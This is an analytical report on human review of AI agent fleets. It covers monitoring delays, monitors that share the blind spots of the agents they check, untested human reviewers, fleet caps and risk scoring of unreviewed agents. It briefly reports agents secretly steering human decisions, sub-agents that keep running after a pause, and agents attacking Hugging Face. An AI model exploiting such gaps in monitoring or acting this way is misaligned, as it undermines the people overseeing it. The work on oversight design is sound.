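Pistillo and colleagues measure the total delay in three parts: from the agent's action to the flag, from the flag to human review, and from review to a fix. OpenAI published a time for each part after an incident during a training run in September 2026. Its monitoring system flagged the agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run 2.5 hours after that.

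The sequence took up to 2 hours and 48 minutes, and nearly 90% of that time came after a person started looking. More reviewers could have saved at most three minutes. The published times don't show why this last part took 2.5 hours. The reviewer may have needed that time to understand what had happened, or to find someone with the authority to stop an expensive run. According to Pistillo and colleagues, OpenAI's documents suggest that staff should dismiss a flag quickly or pause the agent within 30 minutes.

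An agent in the invented fleet takes about 20 actions an hour over a ten-hour day, so it would take 56 more in 2 hours and 48 minutes. If the agent pays suppliers, all 56 could be payments. Research agents can work much faster.

Other delays have been much longer. Anthropic wrote in its risk report that people almost always review a transcript within a week of its creation, and within a few days when a model is newly deployed. That may be fast enough for studying patterns of behaviour, but it is far too slow to recall a payment. In a letter, the office of US Representative Casar criticised Anthropic over an April 2026 incident that went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic found it only when it started to go through the transcripts of its evaluations on July 23. OpenAI had made a similar failure public two days earlier. Almost all of that delay came before anyone had flagged anything,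 so a faster review team wouldn't have helped.

A company can shorten the last part by letting a flag pause the agent automatically until a person decides. At the middle setting in the invented fleet, though, 184 of the 200 daily flags would pause an agent over a transcript without a serious problem. The company might accept that for payment agents and let the others continue. Telukunta and colleagues recommend a separate channel that takes the most severe alerts past the usual levels of review, directly to an executive accountable for the result.

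Pressure to respond faster may also lead companies to let AI agents resolve flags themselves, for example by stopping a job or removing access. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report those cases separately. Otherwise the average response time could fall simply because people were reviewing fewer flags.

### Untested reviewers and shared blind spots

The companies have tested their monitors much more than the human reviewers behind them. Apollo has placed failures of varying severity in real agent transcripts to measure how many Anthropic's and OpenAI's automated reviewers miss. A member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring. The search turned up several new ones, and Anthropic has fixed some of them, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*.

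Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the human review step at either company. Anthropic acknowledges that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its AI summaries or of human review, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work. Apollo tests monitoring for AI companies, so it has some stake in more testing, but the companies' own statements support its criticism.

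The missing number matters because a problem has to get through every stage to be caught:

share caught = share monitored × share flagged × share kept by the filter × share recognised by reviewers

Suppose the invented company monitors 95% of its transcripts, its monitor flags 90% of the serious problems it reads, and a second filter keeps 90% of those. If reviewers recognise 90% of the problems they see, the company catches 69% of serious problems overall. If they recognise only 60%, it catches 46%. The company can't tell which figure is closer to the truth without testing its reviewers, even if it has tested the monitor carefully.

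Summaries make it harder to tell how well human review works. At Anthropic, people choose what to read from flags that AI has filtered and summarised, so a poor summary could make a serious case look harmless. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent had secretly been assigned to favour. The participants were making research decisions, so the percentage probably doesn't apply to reviewing flags, but the trial is still a reason to give reviewers the original transcript along with the summary.

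Monitors may also share the blind spots of the agents they check, a risk Anthropic acknowledges. Its offline monitors run on Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8, so Claude models are checking other Claude models. If an agent mistakes a forged invoice for a real one, a monitor with similar training may well do the same.

Adding another monitor helps only if it makes different errors. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of serious problems. Together they will miss 1% if their errors are independent, but still 10% if they both miss the same problems. The invented fleet has about 1,000 serious problems in 50 working days, so the monitors would miss about ten in the first case and about 100 in the second. Telukunta and colleagues recommend using different underlying models for the most important work. That should help, but models from different companies may still have learned some of the same errors from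 similar data.

Anthropic's main response so far has been to monitor more of its agents' activity. It says it is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Both measures should reduce the number of transcripts that no monitor checks, but they don't address errors that a monitor misses in the transcripts it checks, or errors that a person overlooks.

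Reading a random sample of unflagged transcripts is usually an impractical way to find a monitor's misses, because serious problems are too rare. At the middle setting, the invented company's monitor misses four problems a day among 19,800 unflagged transcripts. Reviewers would have to read nearly 5,000 of them on average to find one missed problem, which would take about 1,240 hours, more than one person's working year. Seeded-error tests, which place known errors among real transcripts, can measure the miss rate with far less reading.

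## Limiting the fleet to what reviewers can handle

A company can also start with the reviewers it has and ask how many agents they can support. It may have no choice if its budget is frozen or qualified reviewers take months to train. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) argues that an overloaded institution rations review whether it means to or not. Without a limit, reviewers spend less time on each item or leave some unchecked, and nobody decides which ones. Setting a limit makes the company decide openly what work to admit instead of letting the quality of review fall unnoticed.

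### The ceiling for the invented fleet

The workload calculation for event reviews also works in reverse:

ceiling = reviewing time available per day ÷ reviewing time each agent needs per day

Each agent in the invented fleet needs one three-minute review a day on average. Together, the 14 event reviewers spend 50 hours a day on reviews, or 71% of their time on duty. That is 3,000 minutes, enough for 1,000 reviews, so the fleet can have at most 1,000 agents.

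On paper, the same people could support 1,400 agents if they filled all 70 hours on duty. But the queue gets longer well before that point:

| Agents | Reviews that wait | Average wait | Reviews that wait over five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32% | 29 s | 1% |
| 1,100 | 46% | 55 s | 4% |
| 1,200 | 61% | 1 min 50 s | 12% |
| 1,300 | 80% | 4 min 46 s | 35% |
| 1,400 | The queue never settles | | |

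The maximum fleet size therefore depends on how much delay the company accepts. A company whose agents only draft emails might be fine with 1,200 agents, but one that has five minutes to recall a payment should probably stay near 1,000.

The ceiling also moves with the escalation rate. The next table keeps the 50 hours of reviewing and the three-minute handling time:

| Escalation rate | Reviewer-minutes per agent per day | Ceiling |
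|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 | 500 agents |
| 0.5% | 3 | 1,000 agents |
| 0.4% | 2.4 | 1,250 agents |
| 0.25% | 1.5 | 2,000 agents |
| 0.1% | 0.6 | 5,000 agents |

Limiting the fleet to what reviewers can handle gives managers a reason to improve their agents, because a more reliable fleet can grow without new reviewers. But managers can also grow the fleet by telling agents to ask for help less often, so a company should raise the limit only after checking a sample of the actions that agents no longer escalate.

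Safety rules can push the rate up instead. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) describes a control layer that sends an action to human review whenever no rule covers it. This default is sensible for a single action, but a new type of agent could fill the queue on its first day because nobody has written rules for its work yet.

Agent reviews set a separate limit. The ten agent reviewers supply 12,000 hours a year, and each agent needs 12 hours on average, so these reviewers can also support 1,000 agents. Halving the escalation rate doesn't raise that limit. If all 24 reviewers could do both jobs, the company could run about 1,350 agents at the lower escalation rate, not 2,000.

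A limit on the number of agents has the same weakness as a staffing ratio because it treats all agents alike. If the 50 high-risk agents again generate half of the event-review work, each uses 30 reviewer-minutes a day, while each of the other 950 uses about 1.6. One more payment agent uses as much reviewer time as 19 ordinary agents, so the company would do better to set its limit in reviewer-minutes.

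### Limits on each reviewer's load

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government's industry department, sets the limit per reviewer. For each risk tier, an organisation defines the most work that one reviewer can sustain in a given period. In the invented company, each reviewer does about 71 event reviews a day. That may be manageable if they are routine approvals, but 71 disputed payments would take much more work.

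The Australian guidance leaves the number to the organisation. Naito suggests finding it by plotting daily workload against errors, such as missed defects and reversed decisions, and keeping the workload below the point where errors begin to rise. A company would need separate plots for different types of review. It would also need a way to discover errors, since unnoticed mistakes don't appear on the plot.

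Once the limit is in place, the organisation monitors measures such as approvals per hour and how often reviewers overrule an agent. Each measure is easy to misread on its own. If the queue stays short while each reviewer's approvals double from 14 to 28 an hour, the reviewers may have better tools, or they may have stopped reading what they approve. A falling override rate could mean that the agents have improved or that reviewers are checking less carefully. Under the guidance, the organisation therefore also tracks how many deliberately planted errors reviewers catch.

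When the review load passes the limit, *Risks and Controls* requires the organisation to slow the agents down, pause low-priority ones or add reviewers. If the invented fleet's escalation rate rises from 0.5% to 0.6%, for example, the daily review work increases from 50 hours to 60.

- **Slowing agents:** the company can cut every agent from 200 actions a day to about 167. Customers wait longer, but every service keeps running.
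- **Pausing agents:** if the high-risk agents still generate half of the work, pausing 17 of them would free the ten hours. The company would have to pause about 317 of the others to free the same amount.
- **Adding reviewers:** one more post, which takes two people, brings the average wait back to about half a minute.

The problem with pausing low-priority agents is that they often use so little reviewer time that the company has to stop a third of them to get through a modest overload. Slowing the whole fleet seems better for an overload that lasts only an afternoon, and hiring more reviewers is better if the escalation rate stays high. If the extra escalations come from one faulty group of agents, the company should pause that group whatever its priority.

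Pausing an agent may not stop its work, either. Some agents give tasks to other agents they start (sub-agents), which can keep running after the original agent stops. *Risks and Controls* recommends shutting down an agent's whole chain of sub-agents along with it, setting time limits on agents, and capping the number of sub-agents that run at once. The cap also helps keep the fleet under its ceiling. If 100 agents in a registered fleet of 1,000 each start five sub-agents, the fleet grows to 1,500 without anyone approving a launch.

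### Restricting what enters review

Naito's proposal applies the limit earlier, when work arrives. It is designed for patent offices, courts and academic journals, where anyone can submit documents and AI makes them easy to produce. The institution caps the total time its reviewers spend, for example at 100 hours a week, and carries unfinished work over to the next week. Software estimates how much work each submission will create by counting features such as its pages and references. It doesn't judge whether the content is correct, because an AI judge could make mistakes and a human judge would use up reviewers' limited time.

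The score divides each feature of a submission by its median in past submissions and multiplies the results. With equal weights, a patent application with twice the usual number of claims and three times the usual length scores six. A short reference list wouldn't reduce the score, since anything below the median counts as one. Submissions that score high or exceed the submitter's allowance take a slower route, where a verified person must personally wait for each one. Naito rejects a fee for this purpose because a rich applicant could easily pay it.

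The cap keeps reviewers from working more than 100 hours a week, but the backlog can still grow. If 120 hours of work enter the queue every week, the backlog reaches 1,040 hours after a year, and a new submission waits more than ten weeks. To keep the backlog small, the institution must also limit how much work enters the queue. If demand keeps growing by a fixed percentage, the share of it that the institution can admit falls towards zero.

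Naito argues for restricting the inflow instead of just hiring because a one-time improvement postpones overload without lowering the load's growth rate. If the review load grows by 30% a year and capacity stays the same, doubling the number of reviewers postpones overload by 2.6 years. Even a permanent 95% cut in the load postpones it by only 11.4 years. For the invented fleet, halving the escalation rate is also a one-time improvement. It raises the event-review ceiling from 1,000 agents to 2,000, but a fleet growing from that size by 30% a year reaches the new ceiling in 2.6 years.

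But agents may keep improving. If the escalation rate fell 23% a year, the review load would stay level even with the fleet growing 30% a year. Waymo's vehicles requested help less often per mile as their software improved, which makes a continuing fall plausible, though perhaps not at that speed. Naito presents the design as a way to gain time. In Naito's simulation, which rests on assumed values, the design postpones overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening supervision alone, and the advantage usually disappears if the effect on load fades within about six years.

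The two proposals fit different companies. Naito excludes cases where an institution controls its own volume of work, such as a hospital whose fixed medical staff use AI for diagnosis. A company that approves every agent before launch is in a similar position and can postpone the next launch. A company that lets any employee build agents looks more like a patent office. It could give each of 20 departments 150 reviewer-minutes a day, enough for five payment agents or about 95 ordinary ones, and let the departments decide which agents to use them for.

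Naito's examples of limits come from institutions that receive documents, not from companies that run agents. In 2026, the research-paper repository arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. In 2007, the US patent office adopted a rule limiting the claims an applicant could make as of right, but withdrew it in 2009 after a court challenge. The European Patent Office charges extra for long applications. When it introduced fees for excess claims, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. Employees might respond similarly to a cap on agents by combining three agents into one. This is another reason to count reviewer-minutes rather than agents.

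Some organisations already have an informal limit. According to *Risks and Controls*, many agent systems never get beyond the experimental stage because risk assessors won't approve behaviour they can't characterise. This keeps fleets small, but the cause is more uncertainty about the agents than a shortage of review hours, so hiring more assessors wouldn't necessarily raise the limit.

### The cost of making agents wait

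One objection to limiting the fleet is that a company loses money when agents that could be working wait for people. Anthropic's experience seems to support this. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) call human attention the bottleneck for the output of the company's agents. By August, the agents that employees direct interactively were working six times as many hours as the employees. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* quotes an engineer describing "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention."

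The 80% idle time that Pistillo and colleagues cite comes from the same study. TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older* describes it as a share of interactive session time, which would leave out agents that work on their own. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* interprets the waiting as pauses for instructions, decisions, feedback or approvals. Under that interpretation, an agent that has finished a task and is waiting for the next one would count as idle even if there was nothing to review. The 80% is therefore a poor estimate of how much idle time a cap on reviewers' workload would cause.

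*Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Unlike an idle employee, an idle agent draws no salary. The business loses the value of the work left undone, and more output isn't always worth more. NDTV reports that Anthropic's engineers submit about five times as many code changes as they did six months earlier, but the study notes that more code isn't necessarily better.

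A company can compare that value with the cost of hiring. To run 1,200 agents instead of 1,000, the invented company would need two more event reviewers and two more agent reviewers. At an assumed $100,000 each, they would cost $400,000 a year, or $8 per working day for each additional agent. If each additional agent saves $20 a day, the company should hire the reviewers and use the cap only until they are ready. If each saves $5 a day, the company is better off without the additional agents. A permanent cap makes sense mainly when the next agents aren't worth much, or when the company can't find qualified reviewers.

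### Competitors who don't wait

Competition may make a cap hard to keep. Pistillo and colleagues argue that human steps become a greater burden as a company automates everything around them. In the earlier example of a software change, skipping the review makes the process only 1.25 times as fast if a person writes the code, but five times as fast if an agent does. The companies that have automated the most are therefore the most tempted to drop human review, even more so if they believe that an early lead in AI could become permanent.

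This objection is serious for AI developers but much weaker for a company whose agents pay invoices. A rival that pays its suppliers a few minutes sooner gains very little, and it must also pay for its agents' mistakes. Where competitive pressure is strong, one company's voluntary cap probably won't last unless its competitors face similar rules.

Even leading AI developers sometimes stop work despite competition. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a two-week pause in some of its training in August 2026, after its agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Anthropic announced the same month that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. These pauses show that a company can accept a delay of weeks when it considers the risk serious enough, though both covered only part of the work. The companies acted for security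 and safety reasons, so the pauses aren't evidence that either had too few reviewers.

### Agents that nobody registers

A strict cap could also encourage employees to run agents without telling anyone. Suppose the invented company holds its fleet at 1,000 and frustrated employees start 100 unregistered agents. At the usual rate, about 100 actions a day would miss the review they should get, while the official queue would still look normal. If the company had admitted those agents, the average wait would have risen from 29 seconds to 55. Unless that extra delay is critical, admitting the agents is safer.

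Technical controls can make unregistered agents less dangerous. *Risks and Controls* recommends managing agents through the same system that controls employees' access, with a separate identity and a named owner for each agent. A payment system could then reject any agent that isn't on the register. This doesn't work if an employee lets an agent use their login, because the system then identifies the agent as the employee. The guidance advises against this, but a company still has to detect it, for example by looking for accounts that work faster than a person could.

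The company can also encourage registration by making it quick for simple agents. Naito's design slows down only unusually large or numerous submissions. The company could similarly approve read-only agents within minutes and put only agents that can move money or change customer records on the waiting list. Employees would then have less reason to hide the simple agents, which make up most of the fleet and use little reviewer time.

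## Ordering a backlog of unreviewed agents by risk score

A cap on the fleet limits new launches, but many companies already run agents that nobody has reviewed. Suppose the invented company hasn't reviewed 400 of its 1,000 agents. Its reviewers can't examine all 400 at once, so the company has to decide which to review first and what the others may do while they wait.

### How agents start work without a review

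In TechTarget's *The AI agent governance gap*, David Baum, who runs a company that sells software for governing agents, describes three common ways companies end up with unreviewed agents. Developers build side projects that end up doing real work, then change jobs and forget to switch them off. Departments connect their own agents to outside tools. Software suppliers add agents to products a company already uses, and many of these agents are on by default.

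Reviewing an unreviewed agent is slow if nobody knows what it is for. NHI Mgmt Group, citing Zenity, reports that people who aren't professional developers built 82% of the agents found at very large US companies. If an agent's builder has left and it has no other owner, the reviewer has nobody to ask why it needs its permissions.

Nobody seems to have published a count of agents waiting for review. The nearest figures come mostly from surveys by security vendors, which benefit from large numbers. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, ran one such survey with the vendor Token Security. Its report, *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026), says 82% of organisations discovered at least one agent or automated workflow in the past year that their security or IT teams hadn't known about. A company with one forgotten script counts the same in that figure as one with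 500 unknown agents. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* reports that 47% of organisations can't reliably list all their agents.

A survey for another vendor, Gravitee, comes closer to measuring a share of agents, but accounts of it differ. Shadow AI Watch reports that 47% of agents are not actively monitored or secured, while longform.social puts the average at 53%. The figures add up to 100%, so one account may have swapped the monitored and unmonitored shares. Shadow AI Watch also reports that 85.6% of agents went live without full security approval, but other accounts treat the remaining 14.4% as a share of organisations rather than agents.

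Gravitee claims, in an announcement that CIO Dive (2026) carried, that companies run more than three million agents. It multiplied the survey's average of 36.9 agents per company by the roughly 85,000 US and British businesses with at least 250 employees. The estimate is probably too high if companies already interested in AI were more likely to be in the survey. Even an accurate share of unmonitored agents wouldn't give the size of the backlog, because a company can monitor an agent that nobody has reviewed.

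### Whether the backlog grows or shrinks

The size of the backlog depends on how many agents join it and how many reviews the company completes:

backlog after *n* weeks = backlog now + *n* × (new agents per week − reviews per week)

If the invented company adds 12 agents a week and reviews 10, its backlog grows from 400 to 504 in a year. At 18 reviews a week, the backlog shrinks by six agents a week and is gone after 67 weeks.

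If the 400 agents are spread across the risk tiers like the rest of the fleet, 320 need a two-hour review, 60 need eight hours and 20 need 40 hours. The average review takes 4.8 hours, so eight more reviews a week take about 38 hours, which is the work of 1.7 reviewers. Once the backlog is gone, the company needs only 12 reviews a week to keep up, so it could borrow most of these reviewers from other departments instead of hiring them.

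Removing unused agents takes less work than reviewing them. Only 21% of organisations in the Cloud Security Alliance survey had a formal process for retiring agents, according to The Paypers. Many backlogs therefore probably include agents that nobody needs. If the invented company finds 60 of them and switches them off, reviewing the remaining 340 takes 57 weeks, compared with 67 for all 400.

### Building a score from an inventory

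A company can order the rest by a risk score calculated from its inventory, the list of its agents and what they can do. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) rates an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, such as how many systems it can reach and whether anyone can undo its actions. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) calculates a score out of 100 from six inputs.

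| What the inventory can record | Liu and colleagues | Dutta and Moharir |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Permitted actions, reach across systems, data sensitivity | Riskiest tool, data sensitivity |
| Autonomy | Human supervision, plus a separate autonomy level | Autonomy level |
| Exposure | Number of people affected, ways data can leave | External exposure |
| Missing controls | Not scored separately | Approval steps, logs, emergency stop, excessive credentials |
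| Owner | Not scored | Recorded but not scored |
| Past incidents | Not scored | Not scored |

Neither scheme includes past incidents. A company should probably add them, because an agent that has already paid the wrong supplier twice needs review sooner than an identical one with a clean record.

In ARC, an agent enters the top tier if any dimension scores 3 or if it works fully autonomously, so eleven harmless features can't offset a dangerous one. ARC also calculates an average, but it never decides the tier by itself. A score of 2 on any dimension is enough for the medium tier, and the average can't reach that tier's 1.5 threshold unless some dimension scores at least 2.

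The highest-score rule can put too many agents in the top tier. If each of the twelve dimensions had an independent 10% chance of scoring 3, 72% of agents would end up there. An agent that drafts meeting notes would be in the same tier as the payment agents just because it keeps a long-term memory. A company could use this tier to decide which agents to restrict, but it would need a finer measure to choose next week's 18 reviews.

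AgentRiskBOM gives a finer score, but its labels don't separate agents well. Dutta and Moharir scored 13 open-source agents, and 12 of them fell under the two middle labels out of five. Seven agents combined high autonomy with powerful tools, which Dutta and Moharir treat as a sign that an agent needs early review, but only one of the 13 was labeled "High". They also scored the agents with a second formula, which ranked them similarly (a correlation of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement) but gave the same label to only 46% of them.

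OWASP, a nonprofit organisation that works on software security, scores individual security weaknesses in an agent, not the whole agent. It starts from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10. It then rates ten features of the agent, such as autonomy and memory, at 0, 0.5 or 1 each:

score = [CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × (sum of features ÷ 10) × threat multiplier] × mitigation factor

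Suppose a minor flaw has a CVSS score of 2.1, and the agent's features add up to 6.5. With OWASP's default threat multiplier of 0.97 and no proven protection, the score is 7.1, which counts as high. The same flaw in software with none of these features would stay at 2.1.

A company can require a second signature on risk ratings to guard against managers who understate an agent's risk. In *Recursive Governance* (2026), a scheme for financial companies, the business owner rates an agent's potential impact from 1 to 10, and the chief risk officer or a delegate countersigns the rating.

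### What missing records do to the order

ARC leaves a dimension out of the average if it doesn't apply to an agent. If a company also leaves out unknown answers, the omissions can lower an agent's tier, as in the early Canadian questionnaire. For example, an agent that scores 1 on six dimensions, 2 on five, and 3 on data sensitivity belongs in the top tier. If nobody has recorded which data it can read, its highest remaining score is 2, and it drops to the medium tier. Dutta and Moharir let companies mark fields as unknown, and they warn that incomplete records can hide risk.

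OWASP, by contrast, assumes protections are weak or absent unless the assessor can demonstrate that they work. In the example above, strong and proven protection would cut the score from 7.1 to 4.7, which moves the flaw from high to medium. But under this rule, a harmless agent with poor paperwork can rank above a dangerous one with good paperwork.

*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a rating can depend on the available evidence. It used language models to rate the engineering quality of 30 public agents from their code and documentation. For 12 agents, the models couldn't determine a level because they hadn't seen the necessary files. Judging the same evidence again gave the same level for 27 of the 30, but when the evidence changed, the level stayed the same for only 11 of 22. The ratings measure engineering quality, not how much harm an agent could do, but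 a risk score that relies on the same kinds of files could be just as unstable.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers a tool that repeats each assessment several times and refers the decision to a person if the results vary, according to its *Can your governance keep pace with your AI ambitions?*. This should catch ambiguous evidence, but it may not catch missing evidence, since Naik and colleagues got stable ratings as long as the models were given the same files.

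When an agent's record is incomplete, a company could calculate two risk scores, one using the best possible values for the missing information and one using the worst. Someone can settle the score of an agent that could fall anywhere from 30 to 80 depending on its data access by looking up its permissions, without a full review. If each lookup takes 15 minutes, checking 100 such agents would take 25 hours. Hsu and colleagues give agents without an assurance record a separate status, "unprofiled", which also stops a company from mistaking a blank record for a low risk.

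### Which agent to review first

Reviewing the oldest cases first is simple and hard to manipulate, and every agent eventually gets a review if the company completes reviews faster than new cases arrive. But at 18 reviews a week, a new payment agent at the back of a queue of 400 would wait 22 weeks. Reviewing the agents with the highest risk scores first avoids that delay, but ignores how long each review takes.

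Suppose a payment agent scores 90 and needs 40 hours of review, while five simpler agents each score 60 and need eight hours. If reviewers have 40 hours and start with the highest score, they remove 90 points of unreviewed risk. If they review the five simpler agents instead, they remove 300 points. Reviewing the payment agent removes 2.25 points per hour, compared with 7.5 for each simpler agent.

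The order also affects how much risk the company carries while reviewers work through all six agents. The last column below shows this risk as the sum of each agent's score multiplied by the hours until its review ends. The oldest-first total is based on the assumption that the payment agent arrived third.

| Rule | Points removed in the first 40 hours | Score × hours of waiting, all six agents |
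|---|---|---|
| Oldest first | 120, with the payment agent's review unfinished | 19,440 |
| Highest score first | 90 | 22,800 |
| Most points per reviewer hour first | 300 | 14,400 |

The third rule comes from factory scheduling. Wayne Smith proved in 1956 that a single machine keeps the total cost of delay lowest if it takes jobs in order of their cost of waiting divided by the time they need. The proof compares two neighbouring jobs, A and B. If A goes first, B waits for as long as A takes, and if B goes first, A waits for as long as B takes. Putting A first is therefore cheaper whenever

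A's harm per hour of waiting ÷ A's review hours > B's harm per hour of waiting ÷ B's review hours

If the inequality fails for any pair of neighbours, swapping them reduces the total, so the total is lowest when the jobs are sorted by this ratio. The proof assumes that all jobs are available at the start and that their lengths are known. Reviewers often can't tell in advance that an agent needs 40 hours, so the company would have to estimate the time from similar reviews.

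It also matters how much of the harm a review would prevent. Suppose a review removes 60% of the payment agent's risk, because reviewers can tighten its payment limits, but only 10% of the risk from the simpler agents. Forty hours of review would then remove 54 points if spent on the payment agent and 30 if spent on the other five. The backlog should therefore be ordered to maximise the expected reduction in harm per reviewer hour, not the score per hour.

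### When a score is only a ranking

Comparing 90 points with 300 assumes that an agent scoring 90 has one and a half times the expected harm of an agent scoring 60. Suppose instead that, without a review, the payment agent would cost the company an average of $50,000 a year and the five simpler agents would cost $2,000 each, or $10,000 in total. The payment agent should then go first. Since its review takes five times as long as a simpler agent's, it should go first whenever its expected harm is more than five times as large, assuming that reviews remove the same share of harm from each agent.

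Many scores show only which of two agents is riskier, not by how much. OWASP states that its scores are "not interval data", so the step from 5 to 6 may not represent the same amount of harm as the step from 9 to 10. It advises companies not to average scores and to treat those within the same severity band as equal. By that reasoning, dividing an OWASP score by review hours has no clear meaning either. If a company changed each score of 60 to 10 and left the 90 alone, the order by score would stay the same, but the payment agent would move from last to first under the points-per-hour rule.

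*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) shows that risk matrices, which combine a band for likelihood with a band for severity, can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose medium likelihood starts at 10% a year, and medium severity covers losses from $10,000 to $100,000. One agent has an 11% chance of losing $11,000, an expected loss of $1,210. Another has a 9% chance of losing $99,000, an expected loss of $8,910. Both are medium in severity, but the first is medium in likelihood and the second is low, so the first ranks higher even though the second's expected loss is about seven times as large.

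Cox also showed that a matrix can do worse than choosing at random when the most severe risks tend to be the least likely. That may well be true of a fleet of agents, since companies usually test payment agents more carefully than notes agents.

The company can avoid some of these problems by estimating losses in dollars, even roughly. A reviewer might judge that an agent has about a 5% chance each year of an error costing about $200,000, which is an expected loss of $10,000 a year. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of three. But across the 400 agents, review lengths differ by a factor of 20 and expected losses may differ by a factor of several hundred, so rough estimates can still put many of the agents in a sensible order.

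### Whether scores predict harm

Software security is the closest comparison, because researchers can check which vulnerabilities attackers later used. A 2014 study by Luca Allodi and Fabio Massacci found that fixing a vulnerability just because it had a high CVSS score was no better than picking vulnerabilities at random. Whether someone had published working attack code was a much better guide.

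CVSS measures how bad a flaw is, not how likely an attack is, so this test is a little unfair to it. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) was built for the second purpose. It uses past attacks and other data to estimate the probability that attackers will exploit a vulnerability within the next 30 days. FIRST, the organisation of security teams that maintains both systems, compared them on vulnerabilities published by October 2023:

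| Vulnerabilities to fix | Share of all vulnerabilities | Share of exploited ones included | Share of those fixed that attackers exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS score of 7 or more | 57% | 82% | 4% |
| EPSS probability of 10% or more | 3% | 63% | 65% |

A random 57% of vulnerabilities would include about 57% of the exploited ones, so CVSS did better than chance here, unlike in the earlier study. But a team following EPSS would do about a twentieth of the work and still fix almost two-thirds of the exploited vulnerabilities. FIRST has updated EPSS since then, so the current figures may differ. EPSS also estimates only the likelihood of exploitation, and a company would need the severity too to calculate expected harm.

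There seems to be no comparable test for AI agents. Liu and colleagues illustrate ARC with an example, and Dutta and Moharir compare their score with another formula rather than with incidents. Naik and colleagues propose a study to validate their levels but haven't carried it out. They cite a test of another scheme, CLEAR, in which 15 managers judged how ready agents were for deployment. CLEAR's combined score had a correlation of 0.83 with those judgments, compared with 0.41 for accuracy alone. The score agrees closely with expert opinion, but the experts could be wrong about which agents will cause harm.

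EPSS works because security teams share records of attacks on the same software. Companies have no similar shared record of agent failures, and a single company usually has too few serious incidents to train a model. A company can still test its own score by having reviewers give high-scoring and low-scoring agents equally long reviews, as in the comparison of tiers, without seeing the scores. If they find serious problems in 20% of one group and 18% of the other, the score isn't helping much.

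### What waiting agents may do

The order may be wrong, so the company needs to limit the harm unreviewed agents can do. OWASP recommends reducing an agent's autonomy, restricting its tools, shortening its memory or adding human oversight when the agent's own features account for most of its risk score. A company can apply most of these limits in far less time than a 40-hour review takes. A single payment agent without a cap might lose $500,000 overnight. If each of the 20 high-risk agents in the backlog can pay out at most $5,000 a day, together they can lose no more than $100,000 a day.

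Requiring human approval for every payment would be safer, but it moves work to the event reviewers. If each of the 20 agents makes 30 payments a day, 600 approvals at three minutes each take 30 hours a day, on top of the 50 hours the event reviewers already work. If people approve only each agent's three largest payments each day, the extra work falls to three hours a day.

These limits are reliable only if software enforces them. When an agent exceeds its permitted scope, only 11% of the organisations in the Cloud Security Alliance survey block the action automatically. Another 38% require a person's approval, and 24% require the action to be recorded. On a shared platform, a company could withdraw the payment tool from every agent awaiting review at once.

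The strictest limit is to stop an agent until its review is complete. The US Department of Labor told FedScoop that it had paused or discontinued every AI use that fell short of the federal safeguards. Agencies can waive a safeguard that would seriously impede critical operations, but they have to report the waiver publicly. A company could make a similar exception for an agent that runs payroll, with an expiry date and the name of the manager who approved it.

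When a company sets the review order, it should also count the cost of restricting an agent. Suppose a cap reduces the payment agent's expected harm from $50,000 a year to $2,000, but causes delays that cost $30,000 a year in late fees and lost discounts. Based on harm alone, its 40-hour review would score $50 per hour of review and rank below the eight-hour reviews of simpler agents, which score $250. With the delays included, waiting costs the company $32,000 a year, or $800 per hour of review, so the payment agent should still come before the simpler ones.

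### Agents that never reach the front

Ordering by points per hour can leave the payment agent waiting indefinitely. Every new agent that offers 7.5 points per hour goes ahead of its 2.25, and with 12 arrivals and only ten reviews a week, reviewers may never get to it. To prevent this, the company can raise an agent's priority as it waits:

priority = (expected reduction in harm ÷ reviewer hours) × (1 + weeks waited ÷ 13)

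With this formula, the payment agent would match a newly arrived simple agent after about 30 weeks. That wait may be acceptable for an agent with read-only access, but it's too long for one that makes payments. The company should therefore also set a fixed limit on waiting time for the top tier, such as four weeks. Neither measure adds review time. At ten reviews a week, the backlog still grows by two agents a week, and moving one agent forward makes others wait longer.

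The company needs to check low-scoring agents at random, as in the tier audit. It could reserve two of its 18 weekly reviews for this, which would take about four hours a week. After six months, reviewers would have examined 52 of the 320. If five had serious problems, the best estimate for the whole group would be about 30, with a plausible range of roughly 10 to 65. Whatever the true number, the company would know that its score was missing serious cases.

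### Scoring agents again after a change

A risk score, like a clearance, can go out of date when an agent's tools or permissions change. Connecting the agent to others can also change its score. Under ARC, a system of several agents takes the highest tier of any agent in it, so connecting a notes agent to a payment agent puts the combined system in the top tier.

Software can find many of these changes by comparing records. Dutta and Moharir introduced 33 changes into their 13 agents' records, such as new tools, wider permissions and disabled logs, and their program identified all of them correctly. But software can find only changes that appear in the records. In Baum's example, an agent's access changes because an administrator changed the permissions of the user it works for. An inventory that reads permissions directly from the company's access system would catch this, while one that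 relies on the owner's description probably wouldn't.

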